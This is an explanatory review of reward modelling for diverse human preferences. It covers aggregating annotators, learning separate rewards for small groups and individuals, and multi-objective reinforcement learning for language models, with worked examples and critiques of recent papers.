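The researchers tested the method on 43,834 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4o-mini simulated 200 people based on each person's answers to a survey of about 500 questions, and the researchers treated a linear reward fitted to each persona as its true reward. With 200,000 comparisons, the angle between the estimated and true average rewards was 63 degrees with ordinary fitting and 41 degrees with the Sign Estimator. Ordinary fitting ranked about 13% of pairs wrongly, compared with less than 8% for the Sign Estimator. The method also beat a procedure that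 sorts users into two, three or five groups and fits a reward model to each, even though that procedure uses information about who made each comparison.

These gains did not require the simulated preferences to be exactly symmetric. But on a typical pair, two personas differed by only about 10 percentage points in their probability of choosing a given answer, so the test is weak evidence about small groups with very different tastes. The Sign Estimator's lead widened when the researchers scaled up every persona's departure from the average, but this scaling doesn't make the population any more lopsided. The method is also harder to optimise because counting disagreements gives no useful gradient, so the researchers replaced the count with a smooth approximation that they made steeper during training.

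### Witnesses or voters?

Better estimation helps only if the average is worth estimating, and that depends on why annotators' judgements count. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence, either about a fact or about what their community thinks. Or they may have authority, meaning their decision counts because of who they are, not because it is likely to be correct.

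Averaging away disagreement makes most sense when annotators are all trying to judge the same fact, such as the right dose of a medicine, and sometimes make mistakes. If each of 11 annotators has a 70% chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority is right 92% of the time. Overruling the minority isn't unfair to them, because they wanted the right answer too. The same reasoning applies when annotators stand in for the designers. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, says the researchers were aligning the model to their own preferences and screened prospective annotators partly by how often their judgments matched the researchers' own.

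If annotators instead provide evidence about their community, for instance about whether a word is offensive, their disagreement is part of what developers want to measure. Coyne argues that the reward model should receive the share of people who hold each view, not just the majority view.

Annotators with authority resemble a small legislature. Coyne argues that they need to be a representative or random sample of the population, and that designers must agree to be bound by their decisions. If 30% of such a group votes against a response, the other 70% can't treat those votes as mistakes to correct. An average settles this conflict by setting some people's losses against other people's gains, which needs a moral defence. Coyne notes that majority rule is the usual starting point, and that it is easier to accept when people who lose one vote have a chance of winning others. Someone with a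 few unusual tastes may well be in the majority on most questions, but a group that loses on every question has much less reason to accept the result.

Coyne suggests that confusing these roles can lead developers to neglect minorities. They may recruit annotators to represent the public, then remove those who often disagree with the others, or dismiss their votes as noise. Unclear instructions cause a similar problem. If developers ask for the more "helpful" answer, some annotators may apply company policy while others give their own opinion or guess what most people would say. The average of those labels has no clear meaning, however accurately developers estimate it.

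Coyne proposes collecting and combining judgements differently for different qualities. Judgements would be treated as evidence on factual accuracy and as authority on political controversies. On matters of style, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, they would mostly be treated as extension, because a company has a claim to decide how its own product speaks.

That argument is weaker for the length of an answer, which mainly affects the person reading it. If Ana wants a plan for better sleep and Ben wants one line of advice, both can have what they want, provided that developers can find out what that is. Their preferences aren't evidence about a single right length, and neither person needs a say in what the other receives.

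## How can separate rewards be learned from people who supply little data?

To give Ana a plan and Ben a single line, developers need a separate reward for each of them, or at least for people like them. They could divide the comparisons by group and fit a reward model to each part. This suits large groups, but a group in the long tail may have too few comparisons to fit a reward model at all.

### What a small share costs

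Take a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, and suppose that 50 features describe each response, such as its length, its warmth and its use of lists. If a group's reward is a weighted sum of these features, developers have to estimate 50 weights for it. Even in good conditions, where the features vary independently and on the same scale, n comparisons leave an error of about

$$2\sqrt{\frac{50}{n}}$$

The error is the distance between the estimated and true lists of weights, and we can take the true list to have length 1. A group that supplies half the data has 5,000 comparisons and an error of 0.2, while a group that supplies 2% has 200 comparisons and an error of 1.0, which is as large as the weights themselves.

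Now suppose there are many groups, but each group's weights are a mixture of the same two patterns, each a list of 50 weights. Developers can estimate the patterns from all 10,000 comparisons, with an error of roughly 2√(100/10,000) = 0.2. They then need a group's own comparisons only to estimate how much of each pattern it has, which adds an error of about 2√(2/n). For the 2% group, this second error is also 0.2. The squares of independent errors add, so the total error is 0.28 instead of 1.0.

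| Group's share | Comparisons | Error, fitted separately | Error, shared patterns | Pairs misranked, fitted separately | Pairs misranked, shared patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 6% | 6% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 10% | 7% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 13% | 7% |
| 5% | 500 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 18% | 7% |
| 2% | 200 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 25% | 9% |

Sharing helps the smallest group a great deal but does not help the largest. By the same arithmetic, a reward for one individual is hard to learn, because 30 comparisons from that person still leave an error of about 0.5 when estimating just two numbers.

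### Sorting people into groups

To fit a reward model for each group, developers also need to know who belongs to it. Chakraborty and colleagues infer this from people's choices with a procedure called expectation-maximisation. Developers pick the number of groups and start with that many reward models. They assign each person to the model that gives that person's choices, taken together, the highest probability, then refit each model on its members' comparisons. Some people may now fit a different model better, so the developers reassign everyone, refit, and repeat until the groups stop changing.

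In the experiments where GPT-4 played the users, this loop placed all 60 training users in the right group after the fourth iteration, for each of three pairs of groups. The test was easy because the two groups were equal in size and had contrasting instructions, and the researchers had set the number of groups to two.

How much data each person must supply depends on how much the groups' preferences differ. Suppose the reward model for a person's own group gives each of their choices a probability of 70%, and the other group's model gives it 30%. Then one comparison per person is enough to assign 70% of people to the right group, and five comparisons raise this to 84%. If the probabilities are 55% and 45%, five comparisons assign only 59% correctly, which is little better than guessing.

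With a single comparison per person, the loop can find groups that don't exist. Suppose 100 people each compare the sleep plan with the one-line answer once, and 70 pick the plan. The loop can put those 70 in one group and the other 30 in another, and fit two models that predict every vote. It would do this even if all 100 people had identical tastes and each had a 70% chance of picking the plan.

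The number of groups is also hard to choose. If developers ask for two groups in the population with one group of 40% and thirty groups of 2%, the thirty small ones may have to share a reward model, which brings back the averaging that separate models were supposed to avoid. If they ask for 31, each small group's model has only 200 comparisons to learn from in a dataset of 10,000.

### Sharing what people have in common

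MaxMin-RLHF trains the policy for whichever group is doing worst, but it identifies that group only from its estimates of each group's reward. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, tested the method when the worst-served group is also small. They repeated the MaxMin-RLHF film-review experiment and varied the share of data from the minority, which wanted concise reviews, from 1% to 20%. As that share shrank, the reviews generated for the minority got worse, and the minority came close to parity with the majority only when it supplied about a fifth of the data.

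Their alternative writes each group's list of weights as

$$\theta_u = B\,w_u$$

The columns of B are patterns that every group shares, and w_u gives the amount of each pattern in group u. The amounts are never negative and add up to 1. Developers fit B and all the w_u together, using everyone's comparisons for B and only group u's comparisons for w_u. Researchers call this kind of reward model low-rank because a few patterns replace a long list of weights.

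The researchers compared the two methods on film reviews, school maths problems and single-turn dialogue. In a new version of the film-review task, the majority wanted short reviews, and the minority wanted positive ones that were also fairly short. In the maths task, both groups valued correct answers, but the majority wanted brief solutions and the minority wanted long, Socratic ones. The table gives the minority's average score on these two tasks (higher is better).

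| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared patterns | Maths, separate models | Maths, shared patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| Policy trained on the true rewards | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

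Sharing helped on the reviews with every amount of data tested. On the maths problems it helped with up to 10% of the data, but separate models did better with 15% and 20%, even though Mukherjee and colleagues describe their method as consistently better. The separate models also did worse with 5% of the data than with 1%. More data shouldn't hurt, so chance differences between training runs probably account for some of these gaps.

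It's not clear why sharing helped. The review and maths tasks each had only two groups, and the researchers allowed two patterns for the reviews and 16 for the maths. With at least as many patterns as groups, the patterns can just be each group's separate weights, so the saving calculated above disappears. The improvement may instead come from the training process, in which the model could learn what the groups have in common before it learns how they differ.

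The theory has a similar gap. Mukherjee and colleagues use a bound from earlier work on the error of a separate model for one group. This bound shrinks with the square root of the amount of data from that group. They state that with shared patterns, the error for every group shrinks with the square root of the size of the whole dataset. That can't hold for very small groups, because nobody could work out a group's mixture of patterns from a single comparison.

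#### A code for each person

Variational preference learning (VPL) dispenses with groups. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, describe how it works. One network, the encoder, reads a set of comparisons from one person and produces a short list of numbers, z, that is meant to summarise that person's taste. The reward model takes z as an extra input:

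$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid z) = \sigma\big(r(y_1,z) - r(y_2,z)\big)$$

Developers train both networks together. For a new user, they collect some comparisons, run the encoder on them and use the resulting z. The encoder needs a fixed number of comparisons, so it doesn't work for a person who has answered fewer.

VPL can also fail through "posterior collapse", in which z stops carrying information about the person and everyone gets the same reward. Kalra and colleagues observed this in their experiments. In a simulated kitchen where some users wanted a robot to open the microwave and others wanted it to move the kettle, VPL correctly predicted 50.4% of held-out choices, compared with 50.0% for one shared reward model.

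Their own method doesn't require a record of who made which comparison. It first trains an encoder, without preference data, to turn a recording of a robot's behaviour into a list of numbers. For each comparison, it subtracts the rejected recording's numbers from the preferred one's. It then applies principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which these differences vary most. A new user answers some comparisons, and each direction is weighted by how well it predicts the answers. The weighted sum of the directions is that user's reward.

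The directions mostly describe how the recordings differ from one another, and the votes have little effect on them. Swapping the preferred and rejected recordings reverses a difference without changing the line it lies on, so votes influence the directions only through the average difference. The method learns what a new user wants from that user's own answers, so it doesn't get around the problem that single anonymous votes can't be sorted into groups.

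On a reaching task with four possible goals, the method predicted 93.5% of choices, compared with 54.7% for a single reward model and 52.0% for VPL. With four kitchen tasks, it predicted 72.2%, but the policies trained on its rewards completed the user's preferred task only 4.6% of the time. When the method was given the identity of the person who made each comparison, it predicted 78.4% of choices, and the policies succeeded 66.1% of the time. A reward can evidently predict most choices and still be a poor target for training. These were simulated driving and robot tasks in which each user wanted exactly one thing, so the results are little evidence of how the method would handle people's tastes in text.

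#### Tastes that nobody else shares

Every method that shares patterns across users needs data in which those patterns can be found, and differences between users can help. Suppose the patterns are brevity and completeness. If everyone wants them in the same proportion, developers can learn only that combination from the comparisons, and no learned pattern will match a later user who cares only about brevity. Developers can tell the two patterns apart if some users lean towards brevity and others towards completeness.

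A taste found only in the tail gets no such help. Imagine that 2% of people want jokes in their answers and nobody else cares either way. Only those people's 200 comparisons contain information about jokes, so estimating a third pattern for jokes is about as hard as fitting a separate reward model. If the developers have allowed only two patterns, the best overall fit will usually use both for the other 98%. The group's reward will then be built from other people's tastes, and it may look accurate if jokes matter in only a few of the comparisons. Principal component analysis has a similar weakness, since it drops any direction along which the sampled responses hardly vary. Kalra and colleagues also have to set the number of directions in advance.

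### Starting from the majority's model

Another option is to train a reward model on data from everyone and then adjust it for a minority. The adjustment needs less data than training a new model, because the model has already learned what most people agree on. However, it may make the model worse at predicting the majority's preferences.

Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this in *PAFO*. They start with a personalised reward model that has a learned code for each user and also reads some of the user's past choices. After training it on everyone, they copy it for each minority group and continue training each copy on that group's data. They then train one final model to reproduce the judgements of these specialist copies. For each comparison, the final model learns to match the reward gap given by the specialist for that user's group, and it also keeps learning from the actual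 choices. It starts as a copy of a minority specialist and doesn't need group labels after training.

For the main test, the researchers adapted the DSP dataset so that one preference type covered 60% of users, another covered 25%, and three others covered 5% each. The table gives the share of choices that each model predicted.

| Reward model | Minority types | Majority types |
|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 31.5% | 78.8% |
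| VPL | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| Personalised model | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Personalised model, minority data weighted more heavily | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| Minority specialist | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| PAFO | 74.5% | 78.7% |

The model for everyone did much worse than guessing on the minority types because it applied the majority's taste to people who often wanted the opposite. Zhao and colleagues emphasise PAFO's 43-point gain over that model, but 38 of those points came from the personalised model that PAFO builds on, and PAFO added about five. Those five points are still worth having because PAFO gained them without lowering the majority's score, whereas giving minority data more weight lowered it by two points. On a second dataset, PersonalLLM, PAFO also gained about five points for the minority. The method requires someone to label the groups for training, which is difficult when the tail consists of many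 small, unidentified groups.

Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, adapt an existing reward model to a single country, using PRISM data from seven countries. They first discard most of the comparisons on which the existing model already agrees with the person from that country, as these have little to teach it. They then weight each remaining comparison by

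$$W = \min\big(e^{(r(y_w)-r(y_l))/T},\, 1\big)$$

where r is the existing model's reward, y_w is the response the person preferred, y_l is the one they rejected, and T controls how fast the weight falls. With T = 1, a choice that the existing model puts behind by 0.5 has a weight of 0.61, and one that it puts behind by 3 has a weight of 0.05. The method therefore learns most from mild disagreements and nearly ignores strong ones.

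A small reward model from OpenAssistant averaged 58.6% accuracy across the seven countries before any adaptation, 62.1% after ordinary training on each country's data, and 63.4% with the tuned version of the new method. The paper's headline gain of up to seven points comes from Mexico alone. The larger Tülu 3 reward model reached 62.9% with ordinary training and 61.8% with the tuned method. Weighting without discarding anything reached 63.0%, no real improvement over ordinary training.

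Oh and colleagues give strong disagreements little weight because they may be mistakes or extreme views, and they want a model that reflects a country without being skewed. This is a serious drawback for long-tailed preferences. On the comparisons where people disagreed with the existing OpenAssistant model, a model trained the ordinary way predicted 27.4% of choices correctly, and adding the weighting alone lowered this to 18.2%. Some of the discounted choices were surely slips, but others may have reflected preferences that a separate reward is supposed to capture, and it's impossible to tell which from a single vote. Countries are also a rough way to group people, since demographics improved the prediction of PRISM choices by at most a point.

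### When nobody knows who voted

If developers can't link votes to people or groups, they can still record that people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues do this with distributional preference learning. Instead of one score, their reward model gives each response a range of scores, for example a normal distribution with mean m(y) and standard deviation s(y). The probability that y₁ beats y₂ is then

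$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{m(y_1)-m(y_2)}{\sqrt{s(y_1)^2+s(y_2)^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, y₁ wins 76% of the time. If both standard deviations are 3, it wins only 59% of the time. Training adjusts the means and the standard deviations until these probabilities fit the votes.

Siththaranjan and colleagues compute r², the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses' mean scores. The rest comes from the spread of scores within each response. A low r² can serve as a warning that people are judging by different standards. It was 0.89 on Anthropic's helpfulness labels and 0.77 on the harmlessness labels, but fell to 0.53 when the researchers mixed the two sets without identifying them to the model.

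Developers can also use the spread to rank responses more cautiously, by comparing a very low percentile of their scores instead of the mean. In the jailbreak test, a distributional model that gives probabilities to a fixed set of scores ranked the harmful answer higher 32.1% of the time when using the mean and 13.4% of the time when using the first percentile. The ordinary model trained on the same labels did so 25.1% of the time. The distributional model's accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2% with either method, two points below the ordinary model's.

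This kind of caution avoids answers that some people would hate. It also rules out answers that a small group would love and others would dislike, because those answers also have a wide spread and a poor first percentile. The model captures how opinions of an answer differ but not who holds which opinion.

#### Fixing the scale

The spread is also hard to pin down from votes. If every mean and every standard deviation doubles, the formula gives the same probabilities, so no number of comparisons can establish how wide the spread really is. Fang and colleagues solve this with two anchors, which are fixed quality bars, one low and one high. For each response, the model also learns the probability of clearing each bar. If the bars are at τ₁ and τ₂, and q₁ and q₂ are those probabilities, then

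$$s = \frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)}, \qquad m = \tau_1 + s\,\Phi^{-1}(q_1)$$

If the low threshold is 0 and the high threshold is 1, a response that exceeds them 84% and 50% of the time, respectively, has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A response that exceeds them 69% and 50% of the time has the same mean but a standard deviation of 2.

Preference datasets rarely record whether a response is good enough in itself, so Fang and colleagues got these labels from other AI models. With MultiPref votes and labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench rose from 71.7% for an ordinary reward model to 80.4%, but accuracy on a second benchmark, PPE-P, fell from 59.3% to 58.2%. The labels fix the scale, but they also add a capable model's judgments of which responses are good, which may explain much of the gain on RewardBench. These judgments contain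 no information about how much people disagree, which the spread is meant to measure.

#### A set of rewards that splits like the public

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* replaces the single reward model with a small set of them, each with a weight. The set is calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the reward models that score the first higher have a total weight equal to the share of people who prefer it. If 70% of people want the sleep plan, models with 70% of the weight should score it higher. Developers can then train a separate policy on each reward model, and users can choose among the policies or see answers from several. Developers build the set one model at a time, training each new one on the errors that remain.

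The set doesn't have to match any real group of people. Suppose half the public ranks the three sleep answers from shortest to longest and the other half from longest to shortest. Every pair splits 50–50, and the tight paragraph is nobody's favourite. Suppose instead that half the public puts the tight paragraph first, the single line second and the full page last, and the other half has the reverse order. Every pair still splits 50–50, but the tight paragraph is the favourite of half the public. Anonymous votes can't distinguish these populations, so the method accepts any set that reproduces the vote shares.

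A few reward models are enough to approximate the public's vote shares. If we picked k people at random and used their true rewards to estimate the share of the public that prefers a response, the mean squared error would be at most 1/(4k). With 25 rewards, the typical error is therefore at most 10 percentage points. In experiments, the learned sets matched vote shares better than the best possible single reward that always picks a winner, but this is a weak baseline because such a reward predicts a unanimous vote on every pair.

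A set like this can leave out people with rare preferences without much effect on its calibration. A random draw of 25 people includes nobody from a given 2% group 60% of the time, and leaving the group out changes the vote share on any pair by about two points at most. The paper also proves that developers can remove the reward models that disagree most with the public while keeping the set approximately calibrated. It presents this as protection against extreme views, but the same step could also remove a harmless taste that very few people share.

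## How does reinforcement learning work with several rewards at once?

Developers who have a separate reward for each quality or group still have to train a policy, and a change that raises one reward may lower another. Multi-objective reinforcement learning studies this problem. Most of the field developed around tasks such as running reservoirs and controlling robots, so its results need some adapting before they apply to chatbots.

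### Decision processes with a reward vector

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and a reward for every step. In a conversation, the state is everything written so far, an action is the chatbot's next reply, and whatever the user writes back produces the next state. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, define a multi-objective decision process by changing one part of this. Each step gives a vector of rewards, **r**, instead of a single number. The value of a policy is then a vector too:

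$$\mathbf{V}^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{r}_t \;\Big|\; \pi\Big]$$

The discount factor γ is below 1, so later rewards count for less. The sum inside the brackets is the return of one run, such as one conversation. If the chatbot gives only one reply, there is one step and the value is the average reward vector.

Reward vectors such as (9, 2) and (2, 9), unlike single numbers, can't be ranked until a utility function u turns each vector into one number. When u is unknown or may change, developers need a set of policies to choose from later.

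Hayes and colleagues argue that engineers who fix the weights in advance are making a decision that belongs to the people affected, and making it before anyone has seen what other weights would produce. They give the example of a machine's wet clutch, which should engage quickly but smoothly. One team built both aims into a single reward and got acceptable results. A later team tried several utility functions and found better policies.

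A set of policies is a coverage set if it contains a best policy for every utility function that might apply. If only weighted sums might apply, it is a convex coverage set. For every weight vector **w**, such a set contains a policy π with

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi} \;\ge\; \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{V}^{\pi'} \quad \text{for every other policy } \pi'$$

There are infinitely many weight vectors, but a few policies may be enough for all of them. Among the four answers to the sleep question, if w is the weight on brevity, the full page has the highest weighted sum when w is below 0.375, the tight paragraph when w is between 0.375 and 0.667, and the single line when w is above 0.667. Three policies, one for each of these answers, would suit every user whose taste is a weighted sum of brevity and completeness.

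### A compromise that no weights select

Maximizing a weighted sum can also exclude a policy that people would want. Suppose developers can choose between three policies, whose values to groups A and B are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). If A's weight is w and B's is 1 − w, the weighted sums are 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. One of the first two sums is always at least 5, so no weights select the third policy, which is a compromise. Yet the compromise is on the Pareto front, since neither of the other policies is at least as good for both groups.

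Tossing a coin before each reply to decide which group to favour gives both groups 5 on average, which is better than the 4 they each get from the compromise policy. More generally, Hayes and colleagues explain that if policies may be random, mixtures of the policies in a convex coverage set can match or beat every policy on the Pareto front, including compromises. Leaving out (4, 4) is therefore a loss only if people object to the random choice.

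A language model trained with a KL penalty may learn to choose between the two groups' favourite responses at random, like the coin toss, even if no one designed it to. Suppose the starting model gives three responses equally often, and their rewards are the three vectors above. With equal weights and β = 0.1, the trained policy gives each group's favourite about half the time and the compromise about once in 44,000 replies. Even a slight change in the weights, to 0.55 and 0.45, makes A's favourite appear 99.995% of the time.

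### Averages or single replies?

Whether the coin toss is acceptable depends on when we apply the utility function. Let **R** be the vector of returns from one run. The two standard criteria are

$$\text{SER} = u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{R}]\big), \qquad \text{ESR} = \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{R})\big]$$

Scalarised expected return (SER) averages over many runs and then applies the utility function u. Expected scalarised return (ESR) applies u to each run and then averages. The two agree when u is a weighted sum. The table shows how they differ when u is the lower of the two groups' scores.

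| Policy | Average for A | Average for B | SER | ESR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always favours A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always favours B | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Compromise | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Coin toss before each reply | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Hayes and colleagues illustrate the difference with a daily commute. If an employer is flexible, an early arrival on one day can make up for a late one on another, so SER fits. If the employer fines every late arrival, each journey has to be on time, so ESR fits. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a patient who is choosing a treatment and cares about their own outcome, not the average patient's.

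Both cases arise with chatbots. When the objectives are qualities of an answer, ESR is usually the better fit, because people read answers one at a time. Tossing a coin to choose between the one-line and full-page answers about sleep gives average scores of 5.5 for brevity and 5.5 for completeness, which are higher than the rambling paragraph's 5 and 5. But someone who wants a reasonable amount of both would always get an answer that scores 2 on one of them.

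When the objectives are the satisfaction of different groups, the choice between ESR and SER depends partly on who reads the reply. ESR fits when both groups read the same text, such as a summary of a public meeting, because a good text next time doesn't make up for one that a group finds useless. SER is reasonable when replies are private, people use the chatbot often and little depends on any one reply.

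Whether the compromise or the coin toss is better for someone can depend on how many replies they receive. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of the average score of their replies, so that very bad results hurt more than very good ones help. The compromise gives everyone a utility of √4 = 2. The coin toss gives an average utility of 1.58 to someone who asks one question, 1.91 to someone who asks two and 2.05 to someone who asks three. The coin toss is therefore better for regular users but worse for people who come once, perhaps with an urgent medical question.

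The choice also affects which algorithms work. Standard methods estimate the value of each state separately, assuming that past rewards don't affect what to do next. Under ESR with a non-linear utility, past rewards do matter. If A has had the better replies so far, the next one should favour B, so the policy has to remember what each group has received. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that widely used methods can also fail to maximise SER when actions have random effects. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) notes that reinforcement learning research had dealt almost exclusively with SER, although many real problems call for ESR.

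### Reaching a non-linear goal through weighted sums

Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, propose a way to pursue goals that are not weighted sums while only ever solving problems that are. They combine m rewards with the formula

$$\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i\, r_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}, \qquad p \le 1$$

where the α's are weights that add up to 1. At p = 1 this is the weighted sum, and lower values of p give more influence to the lowest reward. With equal weights and rewards of 9 and 1, the result is 5 at p = 1 and 4 at p = 0.5. As p goes to minus infinity, it approaches 1, the lower of the two.

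The method turns this formula into a target. Developers choose a level c, and the target set contains every reward vector whose combined value is at least c. Training then tries to bring the policy's average reward vector, after subtracting the KL penalty from each component, as close as possible to that set. Each round has three steps:

1. Find the best policy for the current weights.
2. Average the reward vectors of all the policies found so far, and find the nearest point in the target set.
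3. Use the direction from the average to that point as the next weights.

With the three policies from before, no KL penalty and a target of at least 5 for each group, the method needs two rounds. At equal weights, the policy that favours A ties with the one that favours B. Suppose the method picks the first, which gives (10, 0). The nearest point in the target set is (10, 5). Only B's reward has to rise to reach it, so B gets all the weight in the second round and the method picks (0, 10). The average of the two results is (5, 5), which is in the target set, so the method returns an equal mixture of the two policies.

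This mixture is equivalent to the coin toss, so the method suits people who care about averages but not those who need every reply to be acceptable. Xiong and Singh don't discuss this distinction. They introduce the formula as a way to score each response, which would lead to ESR, but they apply the target set to average rewards, which is SER. The two goals are the same only at p = 1.

They prove that with M comparisons per objective and T rounds, the policy's distance from the target exceeds the smallest achievable distance by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√M and 1/√T, provided the data cover the relevant responses. The practical version needs less computation because it trains one policy per objective only at the start. It then multiplies the policies' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, so later rounds need no more training.

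#### Several groups with different goals

In the multi-group version, every group uses the same objectives, such as harmlessness and humour, but has its own α's, p and c, and so its own target set. Developers can aim for consensus, which means getting as close as possible to the region where all the target sets overlap. Alternatively, they can minimise what Xiong and Singh call malfare:

$$\Big(\sum_{n=1}^{N} \zeta_n\, d_n^{\,2q}\Big)^{1/q}, \qquad q \ge 1$$

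Here d_n is the distance from the average reward vector to group n's target set, and ζ_n is the group's weight. A larger q puts more emphasis on the group furthest from its target.

Under consensus, a group's size doesn't affect its influence, so a group of 2% can change the policy as much as a group of 40%. That could help people in the long tail, but it also rewards any group that sets its c unreasonably high, since the policy keeps moving towards whichever target it hasn't reached. The method can estimate a group's α's by asking its members which objective differs most between two responses, but the group or the developers have to set c.

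Xiong and Singh tested the practical version on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, using existing reward models for harmlessness, helpfulness and humour. With p = 0.5, their method ended closer to the target in nine of ten tests than a method that combines the same policies using fixed weights. Some of the differences were large (0.051 against 0.079, or 0.067 against 0.800) and some were tiny (0.335 against 0.337). Their method also beat a baseline that applied the formula to each response and trained on the result, but that baseline optimised ESR, while the test measured SER.

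The multi-group test had two simulated groups and ten settings. The method came closer to the consensus target than a max-min baseline in seven of them. However, in five of the ten, the second group's target required only that no reward be negative, which the first group's target already required. Those settings effectively had one group, and the method's distances were almost identical to its single-group results. In the other five settings, where the second group made a difference, the method came closer than the baseline in three and ended up farther away in two.

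### Is a single number enough?

Researchers disagree about whether reward vectors are needed. In "Reward is enough" (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximising reward, given as a single number per step, is enough to account for intelligence and all its abilities. They acknowledged that people have several objectives but argued that one number can represent a weighted combination of them, and that a solution to the general problem also solves special cases such as multi-objective learning.

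In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that a single reward is a special case of a vector reward, with length one. They point out that weighted sums miss compromises such as (4, 4), and that no single number can represent a strict priority, where any gain in safety outweighs every gain in speed. An agent that receives only a total also lacks the information it needs to adjust when priorities change, whereas one that learns about each component can adapt almost at once. They also argue from biology that animals balance hunger, thirst, pain and other drives without one master signal, though this is more relevant to how brains work than to how to train a chatbot.

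*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) resolves some of the disagreement mathematically. It gives exact conditions under which a single reward, computed from the latest step alone, can express a goal. The goal must rank all outcomes without cycles and satisfy three other conditions, called independence, continuity and temporal γ-indifference. Independence means that if we prefer one option to another, we still prefer it after mixing both with the same third option.

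Ranking options by the average reward of the worse-off group violates independence, the principle that mixing two options equally with a third should not change which is preferred. If each pair of numbers gives the rewards for two groups, (4, 4) is better than (10, 0) because the worse-off group gets 4 instead of 0. But if a coin toss decides between each option and (0, 10), the average rewards become (2, 7) and (5, 5), and the second option is now better because the worse-off group averages 5 instead of 2. No single reward can produce this reversal, because expected reward always ranks the mixtures in the same order as the original options.

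Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general version. If a single reward ranks all policies in the same order as a rule for combining several expected rewards, then some weighted sum of those rewards also gives that order. The result resembles Harsanyi's theorem about the impartial planner. A single reward therefore cannot express strict priorities or goals of the form "maximise this while keeping that above a threshold". It also cannot express max-min, unless the same reward is lowest under every policy.

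These results are about ranking all policies. Developers who only wanted the compromise to come first could give it a reward of 1 and everything else 0. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that this trick works for any fixed policy that isn't random and doesn't depend on the past. They prefer the stricter standard of ranking all policies because training in complex settings seldom finds the best one, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly. The trick also requires developers to know in advance which policy they want.

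Under ESR, a single numerical reward works for more goals than Vamplew and colleagues suggest. If a chatbot gives one reply and the goal is to make the lower of two scores as high as possible each time, developers can use that lower score as the reward. In a longer conversation, the reward for the latest reply would have to depend on earlier replies, but Bowling and colleagues show that a single reward still exists if it can depend on the whole history. A single reward is still inadequate for non-linear goals about averages and for any goal that may change after training.

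### LEMUR: one reward model for each teacher

The methods so far assume that someone can supply the separate rewards. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) learns them from comparisons while training the policies. The comparisons come from judges called teachers, who are mostly simulated. LEMUR first explores without a reward to collect varied behaviour. Each teacher then compares pairs of short clips from that collection, and LEMUR fits a separate Bradley–Terry reward model to each teacher's choices.

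LEMUR next trains six policies, each on a different weighted sum of the teachers' learned rewards. It stores the experience from all six in a shared memory. After each new round of comparisons, it updates the reward models and uses them to rescore everything in that memory. Each teacher can then choose from the resulting policies.

Adikari and colleagues compared LEMUR with two ways of merging feedback on four simulated control tasks, using two teachers who disagreed. One pooled all the labels and fitted a single reward model, as ordinary RLHF does. The other fitted one reward model per teacher and trained a single policy on the average of their rewards. Both did poorly on every task, and their learning curves stayed flat. Adikari and colleagues plot these results but give no final numbers.

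The LEMUR paper concludes that merging conflicting rewards degrades performance, but its comparison doesn't clearly support this. It scored LEMUR on the best of six policies for each teacher, possibly a different policy for each, but scored the merged methods on only one. Merging also can't explain why the policy trained on the average reward failed to improve. In the Cheetah task, which involves a running robot, one teacher weighted speed and low effort 0.6 to 0.4 and the other 0.4 to 0.6, so the average was close to both teachers' rewards. A policy that maximised this average would give the teachers at least as high a combined reward as any one of LEMUR's six policies. The lack of improvement therefore suggests that training failed. Sharing experience between policies may be part of the explanation, since removing the shared memory hurt LEMUR more than removing any other component.

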